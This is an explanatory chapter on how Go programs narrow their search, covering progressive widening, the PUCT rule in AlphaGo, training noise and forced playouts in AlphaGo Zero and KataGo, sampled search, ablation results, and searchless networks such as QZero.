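A search can start with a short list and lengthen it as playouts accumulate. Coulom called this progressive widening and used it in CrazyStone, with his move predictor supplying the order. A new position first receives 361 playouts without any pruning, one for each point on the board. The program then restricts the search to the highest-ranked moves and adds the next one whenever the number of playouts passes a threshold. The second move becomes available after 40 playouts, the third after 96 and the fourth after 174. In general, move *k* + 1 needs

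100 × (1.4<sup>*k*</sup> − 1) playouts.

Guillaume Chaslot and his colleagues invented the same method independently for their program Mango and called it progressive unpruning. Chaslot (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, gives Mango's schedule, which starts with five moves and adds others sooner:

| Moves on the list | Playouts needed in CrazyStone | Playouts needed in Mango |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,966 | 186 |
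| 20 | about 60,000 | about 2,600 |
| 40 | about 50 million | about 490,000 |

Chaslot attributed the difference to the quality of the predictors. CrazyStone's predictor matched the expert's move about 35 percent of the time and Mango's 23 percent, so CrazyStone could be more selective.

This is soft pruning because every move eventually joins the list in principle, but the thresholds grow so quickly that most moves never do. CrazyStone ran 3,700 playouts per second on the full-sized board, and at that speed the hundredth move would have joined after about 250,000 years. It often left out moves far from the previous one, because its predictor gave so much weight to that distance. Coulom noted that widening therefore tended to produce a local search.

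Even so, the gain in strength was large. Coulom tested CrazyStone against GNU Go with and without patterns in its playouts, then added widening.

| Version of CrazyStone | Wins on 9 by 9 | Wins on 19 by 19 |
|---|---|---|
| No learned patterns | 38.2% | 0% |
| Patterns in the playouts | 68.2% | 0% |
| Patterns in the playouts, and widening | 90.6% | 37.5% |

With better playouts alone, the program won none of its 192 games on the full-sized board. With widening and four times as much thinking time, it won 57.1 percent. Maddison and colleagues' experiments lacked this direct comparison between a search with learned pruning and the same search without it. The result supports the idea that the number of moves was a serious obstacle on the full-sized board, and that even a predictor that played badly on its own was enough to reduce it.

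Widening adds moves in the predictor's order, regardless of the playout results. Even if every move on the list is losing, the search doesn't add the next one until it reaches that move's threshold. Chaslot suggested adding moves faster in such positions, but left this for future work.

### A preference that fades

Mango also used a milder method, progressive bias, which adds a term to the UCT rule:

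*H* / (*n* + 1).

*H* is a score for the move, which Mango calculates from patterns, captures and distance from earlier moves. The term is largest before the move has any visits and shrinks as they accumulate. In Mango, the score dominated the choice when a position had between about 30 and 100 playouts. Between 100 and 500 playouts, the score and the playout results had roughly equal influence, and after that the score had little. The search therefore tries high-scoring moves early, but later chooses mainly by playout results.

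Without bias or widening, Mango won none of 200 games against GNU Go's lowest level on the full-sized board, using 20,000 playouts per move. It won less than 5 percent with only one of the methods and 48.2 percent with both. Against other versions of Mango, the version with both won all 300 games on the large board and 88 percent on the 9 by 9 board. The benefit of narrowing the search seems to depend on the number of moves available. In Lines of Action, which has about 30 moves per position, Chaslot reports that bias helped a great deal but adding widening did not help further.

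These methods came from trial and error. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, looked for one with a mathematical guarantee. He considered a gambler who can choose among *K* slot machines with unknown average payoffs and has a predictor that gives each machine a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The gambler's regret is the amount lost by not playing the best machine every time. Without a predictor, the rule on which UCT is based keeps the regret after *n* plays to at most a constant times √(*K* *n* log *n*). Rosin's rule penalises machines with low weights, and its limit is

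17 × (1/*M*) × √(*n* log *n*),

where *M* is the weight of the best machine.

The limit now depends heavily on the predictor instead of the number of machines. Leaving constants aside, it is lower than the original limit only if 1/*M* is less than √*K*. With 250 moves, √*K* is about 16, so the predictor has to give the best move a weight of at least about 6 percent. If the predictor rates the best move as very unlikely, the guarantee is worse than with no predictor.

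### The rule that AlphaGo used

AlphaGo kept every legal move in its tree and used neither progressive widening nor RAVE. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, adapted Rosin's idea into a rule known as PUCT. At each position on the way down the tree, the program chooses the move with the highest

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

- *Q* is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
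- *P* is its prior, the probability the policy network gave it.
- *N* is the number of visits to the position.
- *n* is the number of those visits that went to this move.
- *c* is a constant that sets how strongly the prior and the visit counts influence the choice.

The second term is a bonus proportional to the prior. It falls each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves. The search will therefore eventually visit every legal move with a nonzero prior probability, but this may take a long time.

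Suppose *c* is 1 and the favourite's *Q* is 0.1 higher than the value the program assumes for an unvisited move. On this scale, that is a difference of five percentage points in the chance of winning. The unvisited move has *n* = 0, so its bonus is *P*√*N*, and the search won't try it until that bonus is at least 0.1. If the move's prior is 0.01, √*N* has to be 10, which takes 100 visits. If its prior is ten times smaller, at 0.001, √*N* has to be 100, which takes 10,000 visits, a hundred times as many.

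These figures are minimums because the favourite also has a bonus. If the favourite's prior is 0.5 and it has received all the visits so far, the waits rise to about 190 and 11,000.

If the first visit gives a good result, the move's *Q* rises and the search soon returns to it. If the result is no better than the assumed value, the bonus has halved, and the move with a prior of 0.01 gets its second visit only at visit 400. Its third comes at visit 900, and its *k*th at visit 100*k*². This is a problem for a sequence that looks good only after a second unlikely move. If that move also has a prior of 0.01 and the same value gap, the search tries it only after 100 visits to the position where it becomes available. The first move gets its hundredth visit after a million visits to the original position. Soft pruning keeps the sequence available, but a search that stops before then will miss it,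 as it would with a hard cut.

The quality of the prior therefore depends on more than its first choice. Silver and colleagues trained one policy network on human games and improved another by having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80 percent of games between the two, yet AlphaGo was stronger with the human-trained network as its prior. Silver and colleagues suggested that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while the improved network had learned to concentrate on a single best one. That would matter under the PUCT rule, because cutting a good alternative's prior from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the search take a hundred times longer to try it.

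### Move 37

The best-known example of an unlikely good move is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Most professionals would not have considered playing there, and Lee took unusually long to reply. David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, said afterwards that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

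Darkforest's rule would have excluded any move with that probability. Even 250 lower-ranked moves would hold at most 2.5 percent of the total, since none could be more likely than the move itself. The moves ranked above it would therefore hold at least 97 percent, and Darkforest stopped adding candidates soon after reaching 80 percent. Under progressive widening, whether the search considered the move would have depended on its rank. If it had ranked fortieth, CrazyStone's schedule would have required about 50 million playouts before considering it.

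With *c* = 1 and a value gap of 0.1, PUCT does not try a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 until the position has had a million visits. AlphaGo used *c* = 5 in its 2015 match against Fan Hui, the European champion, which would reduce that number to 40,000. The version that ran on many machines had 1,202 processors for its playouts, and a single processor thread could run about 1,000 per second, so 40,000 visits to the root, the position on the board, would not have taken long. These figures are rough, because the actual delay depended on how good the alternatives looked, but they suggest that a powerful search can check very unlikely moves at the root. It can't do the same throughout the tree, where most positions receive few visits.

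A network trained on human games gave the move a probability close to zero, but the search selected it over every move the network ranked higher. AlphaGo won the game, and the professional An Younggil called the move "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit". Neither fact proves that it was the only good move or that AlphaGo would have lost without it.

### The cost of asking the network

A policy network makes each visit more useful but slower. AlphaGo's network took 3 milliseconds per position, while the simple pattern-based predictor that chose moves in its playouts took 2 microseconds per move. Tian and Zhu's computer could run about 16,000 playouts per second, but even with four graphics processors it could apply the network to only about 640 positions per second, or one position in the time of about 25 playouts.

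One way to save time is to run the move predictor only on positions that the search visits often. Mango's pattern scores took about a millisecond per position to calculate, roughly a thousand times as long as playing one move in a playout. Mango calculated them only after a position had received 30 playouts. Few positions received that many, so the scores slowed the program by 4 percent.

AlphaGo also added a position to the tree only after enough visits. It then used a quicker predictor's probabilities as temporary priors and replaced them when the network's became available. The search never had to stop and wait for the network, but its early visits to each position relied on less accurate priors.

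Darkforest instead waited for the network at every new position. With 1,000 playouts per move, an early version won 84.8 percent of games against its own network playing without search. Maddison and colleagues, whose search ran ahead of the network, needed 100,000 playouts for a similar result. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the networks differed and a weaker network gains more from search. Still, a search can evidently manage with far fewer playouts if it chooses them well.

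Graphics processors are most efficient when they handle many positions at once, but UCT and PUCT always choose the same path until a new result arrives, so a program that selects 128 positions at once could get 128 copies of the same one. Darkforest added a small random number to each win rate so that simultaneous searches would take different paths. AlphaGo temporarily recorded a few losses for every move on a path being searched, which steered other searches away from it. Both methods send some visits to moves that UCT or PUCT alone would have tried later.

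In *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go*, Jin and Keutzer (2015) also used small networks to choose moves inside the playouts. This slowed their program to between 80 and 170 playouts per second on one graphics processor, but searching with these playouts still helped. A three-layer policy network won 51 percent of games against GNU Go without search and 74 percent with a search whose playouts used a two-layer network. Replacing that playout network with a more accurate three-layer one lowered the figure to 66.8 percent. The more accurate network needed more computation and, as earlier Go programmers had also found with better predictors, made the playouts less useful.

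### Protecting neglected moves during training

Overlooking a good move is more serious in programs that learn from games against themselves, such as KataGo and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. These programs train the policy network to predict how the search divided its visits among moves. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search hardly visits it. The next network is then trained to give the move a low probability too, and the mistake can repeat indefinitely.

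AlphaGo Zero prevented this by adding random noise to the priors at the root of each search during training:

new prior = 0.75 × network's prior + 0.25 × noise.

The noise is a random set of numbers, one for each move, that add up to 1. DeepMind chose a distribution in which most of the numbers are close to zero and a few are large. On the full-sized board, about seven moves in a typical position gain at least 0.01. A move that receives a fifth of the noise gains 0.05, so under the earlier assumptions the search first tries it after four visits instead of thousands. Different moves benefit in each position, so over millions of training positions the search tests many moves to which the network gives a low probability.

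A few visits may not be enough to discover a good move, since the search also has to find the right continuation. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number. In Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the method is called forced playouts. Once a move at the root has received any visit at all, the program keeps returning to it until its total reaches

√(2*PN*),

where *P* is the prior after adding noise and *N* is the total number of visits at the root. For a move with a prior of 0.05 in a search of 600 visits, the minimum is about eight. If the move's first evaluation was 0.3 below the favourite's, PUCT with *c* = 1 would have given it about four.

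Most of these extra visits go to bad moves, and a network trained to predict them would give those moves too much probability. Wu therefore removes such visits from the training data. After the search, the program goes through every move except the most visited one and subtracts the forced visits that PUCT would not have made anyway, given the values the search found. It also drops moves left with a single visit. A move that turned out well keeps its visits, so the network learns to give it more probability.

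Programs use noise and forced playouts in training but normally turn them off in a match, to avoid spending time on probable mistakes. If training never led the network to rate a move as likely, PUCT will then get to that move only after searching more likely ones.

### Searching a random sample

A program can also limit itself to a few moves by drawing them at random, so that no move is permanently excluded. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) applied this method to MuZero, a DeepMind successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns its own model of a game's rules. Thomas Hubert and colleagues designed the new version, Sampled MuZero, for problems such as controlling a robot, where the possible actions are too numerous to list, but also tested it on Go.

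At each new position, the program draws a fixed number of moves according to the network's probabilities, allowing repeats, and searches only those. It must then adjust the priors, because the draw has already favoured likely moves and the original priors would favour them again. If the program draws directly from the network's probabilities, the corrected prior of a move is its share of the draws. For example, if 12 of 20 draws pick move A, seven pick B and one picks C, their priors become 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

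If the network gives C a probability of 0.001, C is missing from about 98 percent of such samples. When C does appear, its prior is 0.05, and the search in the earlier example tries it after four visits instead of 10,000. Its average prior over many samples is still 0.001. Ordinary PUCT gives an unlikely move the same tiny prior in every search, whereas sampling gives it a larger prior in a few searches and leaves it out of the rest. As the number of draws increases, the corrected priors approach the network's own, and the sampled search approaches the full one.

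That suits training, where similar positions come up repeatedly, but it is less reassuring in a match, where a particular position arises once. With 50 draws at the root, about one search in 200 would sample a move as unlikely as move 37.

Gumbel AlphaZero, which Ivo Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022), draws its sample without repeats and divides the visits more deliberately. With 16 moves and 64 visits, the search at the root works like this:

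1. The program takes the logarithm of each move's prior and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which has occasional high values. It keeps the 16 moves with the highest totals. This is mathematically the same as drawing 16 different moves according to their priors.
2. It gives each of the 16 moves one visit, adds a term to each total that increases with the value the search found, and keeps the best eight.
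3. It gives those eight moves two visits each and keeps four, then gives those four moves four visits each and keeps two.
4. It gives the last two moves eight visits each and plays the one with the higher total.

The random numbers allow a guarantee that PUCT lacks when visits are few. Without the search's values, the move with the highest total would be a random draw from the network's probabilities. Once the values are added, another move can overtake that one only if its value is higher. So if the search's values are correct, the program plays at least as well on average as it would by drawing a move from the network, however few moves it examines. In Danihelka and colleagues' experiments, the method matched the best existing results in Go and chess, and its improvement over the older search was largest when visits were few.

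The guarantee is only relative to the network's own play. The best move on the board may not be among the 16, and it usually won't be if the network gives it a very low prior.

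## Did learned patterns close the gap with human players?

In October 2015, ten months after Clark and Storkey published their argument, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol the following March. As Clark and Storkey had proposed, a network trained on expert games determined which moves the search tried first. But AlphaGo also used a second network to judge positions, and it ran on much more hardware than earlier Go programs. Its victories support the case for pruning only if the first network's choice of moves accounted for a large part of AlphaGo's strength.

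### Choosing moves

AlphaGo's policy network had 13 layers. DeepMind trained it for three weeks on 50 graphics processors to predict moves in KGS games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The best version correctly predicted 57.0 percent of moves, about two percentage points more than Maddison and colleagues' network.

That version was too slow for matches. It had 256 filters per layer and averaged its predictions over all eight symmetric versions of the board, so it took more than eleven times as long to run as the network AlphaGo used. AlphaGo's network had 192 filters per layer and predicted 55.4 percent of moves. In Silver and colleagues' comparison of the two, the more accurate network won 69 percent of games without search, but only 5 percent when each network guided a search with the same time per move.

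The same tests help answer a question left over from 2014, whether a network should receive the previous moves as input. With only the stones as input, a 192-filter network predicted 47.6 percent of moves. Adding planes that record how recently each stone was played raised this to 54.7 percent. The network's win rate against the match network rose only from 25 to 30 percent without search, but from 15 to 34 percent with it. So the previous moves helped even in search, where many positions follow moves that no expert would play.

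AlphaGo chose the moves in its playouts with a much simpler predictor than its policy network, one that added up learned weights for small patterns around the candidate move and the previous move. It predicted only 24.2 percent of expert moves, but it was about 1,500 times faster than the policy network, so the program could use it to play whole games.

DeepMind also trained a stronger policy network through self-play. It started as a copy of the network trained on human games and played 1.28 million games in a day against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. Without search, the new network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

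Silver and colleagues compared the self-play network's win rate against Pachi with an earlier figure of 11 percent, which came from Maddison and colleagues' 2014 network. AlphaGo's own human-trained network won 55 percent of its games against Pachi, which ran 400,000 playouts per move in that test. The gain from self-play was therefore smaller than the two published percentages suggest, but it was still large, since the self-play network beat the human-trained one in more than 80 percent of games.

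The human-trained network still guided the search better than the network trained to win, probably because it spread its probability over more moves. Suppose experts choose move A in half of similar positions, B in 30 percent and C in 20 percent. A network trained to imitate them does best by giving the moves those probabilities. Training a network to win does not reward it for keeping B and C probable if A wins slightly more often, and repeated training will push it towards A alone. That is fine for choosing a move to play, but a search also needs good alternatives in case the first choice is wrong. Silver and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

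### Judging positions

The value network has almost the same design as the policy network, but it outputs a single number from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). DeepMind first trained it on the KGS games, which contained 29 million positions but only 160,000 results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone, and the network memorised the results of these games. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and result, was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

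To prevent this, DeepMind generated more than 30 million new games and took one position from each:

1. The program picked a move number at random and played up to that point with the human-trained network.
2. It made one completely random legal move and saved the resulting position.
3. The self-play network finished the game for both sides, and the program stored the winner with the saved position.

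The first two steps gave varied positions, and the strong play afterwards made the result a better guide to who had been ahead. The error was now almost the same on training positions (0.226) and new ones (0.234).

In positions from expert games, the value network predicted the winner more accurately than 100 playouts with the fast predictor. Playouts with the self-play network were slightly more accurate than the value network but took 15,000 times as much computation.

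During a match, AlphaGo gave the value network and the playouts equal weight. If the value network rated a new position at +0.4 and a playout from it ended in a loss (−1), the evaluation was −0.3. The search averaged these evaluations over all visits to a move. It used the policy network's probabilities as priors in the PUCT rule.

The value network is also a form of learned pattern recognition. It corresponds to experts' sense of which areas each side will control, a sense that Clark and Storkey's pruning proposal did not use.

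### The matches of 2015 and 2016

In October 2015, AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. It won one game by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. They also played five informal games at about 30 seconds per move, and Fan won two.

Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent, with 18 international titles. He and AlphaGo each had two hours per game, followed by three one-minute periods. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth. Lee won the fourth after finding an unexpected move, the 78th of the game.

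AlphaGo improved a great deal in the five months between the matches. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later rated the version that beat Fan at 3,144 Elo and the version that beat Lee at 3,739. The newer version had larger networks with more training, and it ran on 48 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. DeepMind had also trained its value network on games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, and repeated that cycle several times. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from the match against Lee which changes mattered most.

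### Removing one part at a time

The earlier version offers better evidence, because Silver and colleagues tested it with parts removed. Each variant had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs. When they removed the policy network, the search took its priors from a simple pattern predictor similar to the one used in the playouts. The table gives the Elo ratings.

| How the program judged positions | With the policy network | With the simple predictor | Difference |
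|---|---|---|---|
| Value network and playouts | 2,890 | 2,077 | 813 |
| Playouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 | 959 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 | 522 |

On the same scale, CrazyStone had a rating of 1,929, Fan Hui had 2,908, and the policy network without any search had 1,517.

The row for playouts only is the closest test of Clark and Storkey's proposal, because the program still judges positions by playouts and only its choice of moves changes. It beat CrazyStone in 5 percent of games with the simple predictor and 98 percent with the policy network. A good enough move predictor could therefore raise an ordinary playout-based search from well below the best existing programs to well above them.

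But it was not enough to match professionals. A rating of 2,416 implies beating Fan Hui in about one game in 18. Adding the value network raised the program almost to Fan's level.

In this table, the policy network adds more points than the value network, which adds 474 with the policy network present and 620 without it. But each figure depends on what replaced the missing part. A program without the value network still used playouts to judge positions, and one without the policy network still used simpler learned patterns to choose moves. No version treated all moves alike, so the tests measure how much better deep patterns were than simple ones and understate the total contribution of learned patterns.

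The ratings are also rough. The version with both kinds of evaluation but no policy network was rated 560 points above the policy network playing alone. At that gap it should have won 96 percent of their games, but it won only 52 percent. There is much stronger evidence that the complete program was better than the reduced versions, since it won at least 95 percent of its games against each of them.

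### Computing power

AlphaGo's rating was 2,181 with one graphics processor and 2,738 with two, but going from two to eight added only another 152 points. The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Its rating was 3,140, only 250 points higher than the version with eight graphics processors, although it used 22 times as many.

On these ratings, the single machine was about even with Fan, and the extra 250 points would let the larger system beat him in about four games out of five. But hardware does not explain AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs. The graphics processors helped by running the deep networks, and without either network, the search on the single machine was weaker than CrazyStone, which ran on 32 ordinary processors.

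Silver and colleagues also noted that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. They credited the policy network with selecting positions more intelligently and the value network with judging them more precisely, and called this approach "perhaps closer to how humans play".

The comparison with Deep Blue leaves out the amount of calculation per position. Judging by the sizes of its layers, AlphaGo's policy network needed about 1.4 billion multiplications for each position. AlphaGo also still examined far more positions than human players do. Even a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed is 20,000 positions per second, whereas the chess masters in Gobet's study examined an average of 58 positions before choosing a move.

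### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned from self-play alone. It began with random weights and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. A single network gave both the move probabilities and the evaluation, and the program used no playouts. Its training repeated a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move, it makes a search of 1,600 visits, guided by the best network so far. For the first 30 moves of a game it chooses among moves in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied, and after that it plays the most visited move.
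2. For every position, it records the share of visits each move received and who eventually won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the visit shares, and its evaluations closer to the results.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Looking ahead shows a problem with A, so the search divides its visits 25, 70 and 5 percent. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 25, 70 and 5. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives B the highest probability, and the search can use its visits to look further ahead from there.

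The quantity that training reduces is

(*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ *π* log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *v* is the network's evaluation and *z* is the result, +1 or −1. The sum runs over all moves, with *π* as a move's share of the visits and *p* as the network's probability for it. In the example, the second part is 1.09 before training and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly.

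The loop works because a search usually chooses better moves than the network guiding it would alone. Training the network to predict those moves improves the next search. Training it on game results as well keeps its evaluations based on who wins.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee match. During training it discovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that people had not known. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only much later in its training.

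Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 60.4 percent of moves in the KGS games, more than any earlier network, and predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training, so a network can play better Go while predicting expert moves less accurately.

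AlphaGo Zero's results undercut part of Clark and Storkey's reasoning but support their proposal. The two researchers expected patterns to help programs because experts rely on them, and they looked for those patterns in expert games. AlphaGo Zero did not need human patterns, but its search depended entirely on learned patterns for move priors and position evaluations. It still needed the search, since its final version was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without it.

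### What made the difference?

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win also makes it less likely that computing power during the game was decisive, since the program used four TPUs and its opponent used 48. But it needed less hardware to play well because it had used so much computation in training. Its 4.9 million training games, with 1,600 visits per move, come to about 1.6 trillion visits if an average game lasted 200 moves.

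Network design also affected playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same collection of self-play games and gave them the same search. Two used the older convolutional design and two were residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. This makes very deep networks easier to train. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and using one network to both suggest moves and evaluate positions, instead of two, added about another 600.

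The gain from combining the networks is evidence that judging positions is important. The combined network's evaluations were more accurate, but it was slightly worse than the separate policy network at predicting human moves, so better prediction of those moves can't explain the gain. Some of the gain came from speed, since one network runs faster than two, and predicting human moves is an imperfect measure of a good prior.

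The strongest evidence for narrowing the search therefore comes from the 2016 tests, in which better move selection alone surpassed every existing program. The same tests suggest that, on a single machine, better move selection would not have been enough for AlphaGo to reach Fan Hui's level. Reaching and passing the best players also took learned evaluation and a lot of computation, at first during matches and increasingly in training. Dividing the credit more exactly would require a version of AlphaGo Zero that lacked only its knowledge of moves or only its judgement of positions, but a single network was trained for both, so there is no simple way to remove just one.

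### A gap in the other direction

By 2017, games on equal terms had become too one-sided to measure the gap. AlphaGo Master, a version that combined the new training method with human games, won all 60 online games it played against leading professionals and then beat Ke Jie 3–0. A handicap could still measure how much stronger the program was, but the human player now needed the extra stones, as CrazyStone had when it beat a professional in 2013.

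In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three two-stone handicap games against KataGo in Seoul. He won the series 2–1.

According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the two stones put Shin 18.5 points ahead before the first move of the deciding game, with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. This estimate assumes very strong play on both sides, so a human player won't necessarily win 99 games in 100. Shin had the same two stones in the opening game of the series and resigned after 245 moves, according to 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026).

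Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, says the game lasted 290 moves and describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. He won the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves. If he began each game 18.5 points ahead, KataGo made up about 14 points in the second game and seven in the third. Shin may have willingly given up some of those points to keep the position simple.

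The time limits favoured Shin. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. The second game lasted four hours and 50 minutes, and KataGo can have used at most about 50 minutes of that.

How much KataGo could search in 20 seconds depended on its hardware. The Korean journalist 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, called KataGo the Go program with the highest specifications in existence, which is too vague to convert into a number of visits. The result therefore measures the gap at one unknown level of computing power, and a faster or slower machine could have required a different handicap.

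Shin's style also limited what KataGo could gain. In the second game he chose an opening with a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board early. In the third he again avoided complicated fights, and an attack beginning with move 80 gave him a large area at the top and in the centre. According to 羊城晚报, when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent has to assume that it has already found the answer, so the best chance of keeping a handicap lead is to avoid fighting. The series therefore tested Shin's ability to protect a lead better than his ability to calculate against KataGo.

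Three games are too few to determine the size of the gap. If Shin's chance of winning each game were only 30 percent, he would win at least two out of three about 22 percent of the time. Other results suggest that a two-stone handicap is not enough for most professionals. According to the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited by 观察者网, KataGo had overwhelmed professionals in earlier games at this handicap, and many observers had thought that even one win would be a success for Shin.

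## How strong is a network that plays without searching?

Clark and Storkey wanted to use learned patterns to shrink the search. If the patterns were good enough, a program could drop the search and play the move its network rated highest. In 2014, Maddison and colleagues' network played this way and lost most of its games to programs that ran 100,000 playouts per move. Both networks and the programs that search with them have improved greatly since then.

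### Go networks on their own

Silver and colleagues tested the final version of AlphaGo Zero with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185 Elo. When it ran the network once and played the most probable move, its rating was 3,055.

A player rated *D* Elo points above an opponent has odds of 10<sup>*D*/400</sup> to 1 of winning. The table shows what this formula predicts for the network alone.

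| Opponent | Rating | Games the network alone should win |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | 3 in 8 |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 1 in 52 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 1 in 210,000 |

Odds like those in the last two rows have to be inferred from chains of results between players closer in strength, because nobody could measure them directly. The scale's prediction was close for one smaller gap, though. It predicts that AlphaGo Zero should beat Master in 87 games out of 100, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 out of 100 in a match with longer time limits.

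A single pass through the newer network came close to matching the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which searched with 176 graphics processors. In 2016 tests, AlphaGo's policy network was rated only 1,517 without search, so searchless play had gained about 1,500 points in under two years.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) gives a similar estimate for KataGo. It rates KataGo's newest network at the time, playing without search, at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, on a scale where the world's top player had 3,845. The figure comes from a chain of comparisons. In one, the network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network that searched with 1,600 visits. Another assumes that ELF OpenGo, a strong program, would beat the best human at least nine times in ten when using 80,000 visits. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate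 would change. As a separate check, slightly older versions of the network, also without search, ranked among some of Europe's top 100 players on the KGS server, where people play less carefully than in tournaments.

Even a very small search of eight playouts per move added about 325 points to KataGo's rating. A search of 512 playouts added about 1,762 points, which took it from weak professional level to more than 600 points above the best human.

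### Learning Go without any search

AlphaGo Zero's network played without search in that test, but it had learned by imitating a search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, January 2026), from the Chinese games company NetEase, describes QZero, a program that does without search in training as well. Its network estimates a Q-value for each of the 361 possible placements and for a pass. The Q-value is an estimate of how well the game will end for the player who makes that move.

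The program learns as follows:

1. It plays against itself, choosing moves at random but strongly favouring high Q-values. Each move's probability is proportional to e<sup>*Q*/0.081</sup>. A win is worth at least 5, so a move that the network rates just 0.19 higher than another is ten times as likely.
2. It stores the positions, moves and results in a memory of up to 300 million entries.
3. It draws stored moves at random and corrects their Q-values. A move should be worth the opposite of what the next position is worth to the opponent, so the target is minus the average of the opponent's Q-values, weighted by how likely each reply is. A small extra term discourages the program from settling on one move too early.

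Only the end of a game supplies a real result. The corrections carry it backwards through the game, one move at a time.

In the first three attempts, the network ended up giving every move the same value and never recovered. A constant value nearly satisfies the rule in step 3 everywhere except at the end of a game, which leaves little error for training to correct. Liu and Wang then trained the network directly on who had won each game before switching to the rule, and this worked in all three attempts.

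QZero trained for five months on seven consumer graphics cards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi, had used 5,000 TPUs just to generate its games. As in training, QZero played without searching, choosing the move with the highest Q-value. Against people on an online server, it settled at 5 dan on a scale that ends at 9 dan. Liu and Wang estimate this at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo, at least 1,500 points below the top professionals.

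The QZero paper describes its result as comparable to AlphaGo, but it means AlphaGo's network without search, which it rates at about 2,200. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 1,517 in the 2016 tests, where the closest rating, 2,177, belonged to a version that did search. QZero's own rating comes from a different scale, so I would not rely on either number. The online rank, that of a strong amateur, is the safer guide.

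QZero shows that a program can learn Go to that level with no search at any stage. It had a smaller network and far less computing power than AlphaGo Zero, and it was still improving steadily when Liu and Wang tested it, so it remains unclear whether it could learn as much.

### Transformers reach Go

The Go networks described so far are convolutional, so they need many layers to connect distant stones. In a transformer, the design behind large language models, a single layer can pass information between any two points on the board. The network calculates how much each point should influence each of the others, a step called attention. This should help with ladders, which depend on distant stones.

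Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer blocks in a network called ResTNet. On the 9 by 9 board, they compared eleven arrangements of six blocks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6 percent of games against a set of KataGo models, and a pure transformer won 39.9 percent. The best arrangement won 60.8 percent. It used the same three-block sequence twice, with two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block.

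The best of the eleven arrangements probably benefited from some luck. Ju and colleagues tested it more fairly on the full-sized board, where they trained a ten-block network of each kind on a million games by strong amateurs. The mixed network won 60.9 percent of its games against KataGo models, while the convolutional one won 53.6 percent, a difference of about 50 Elo points. The mixed network also recognised ladders correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the convolutional one. Both networks searched for five seconds per move, so the gain in strength was measured with search.

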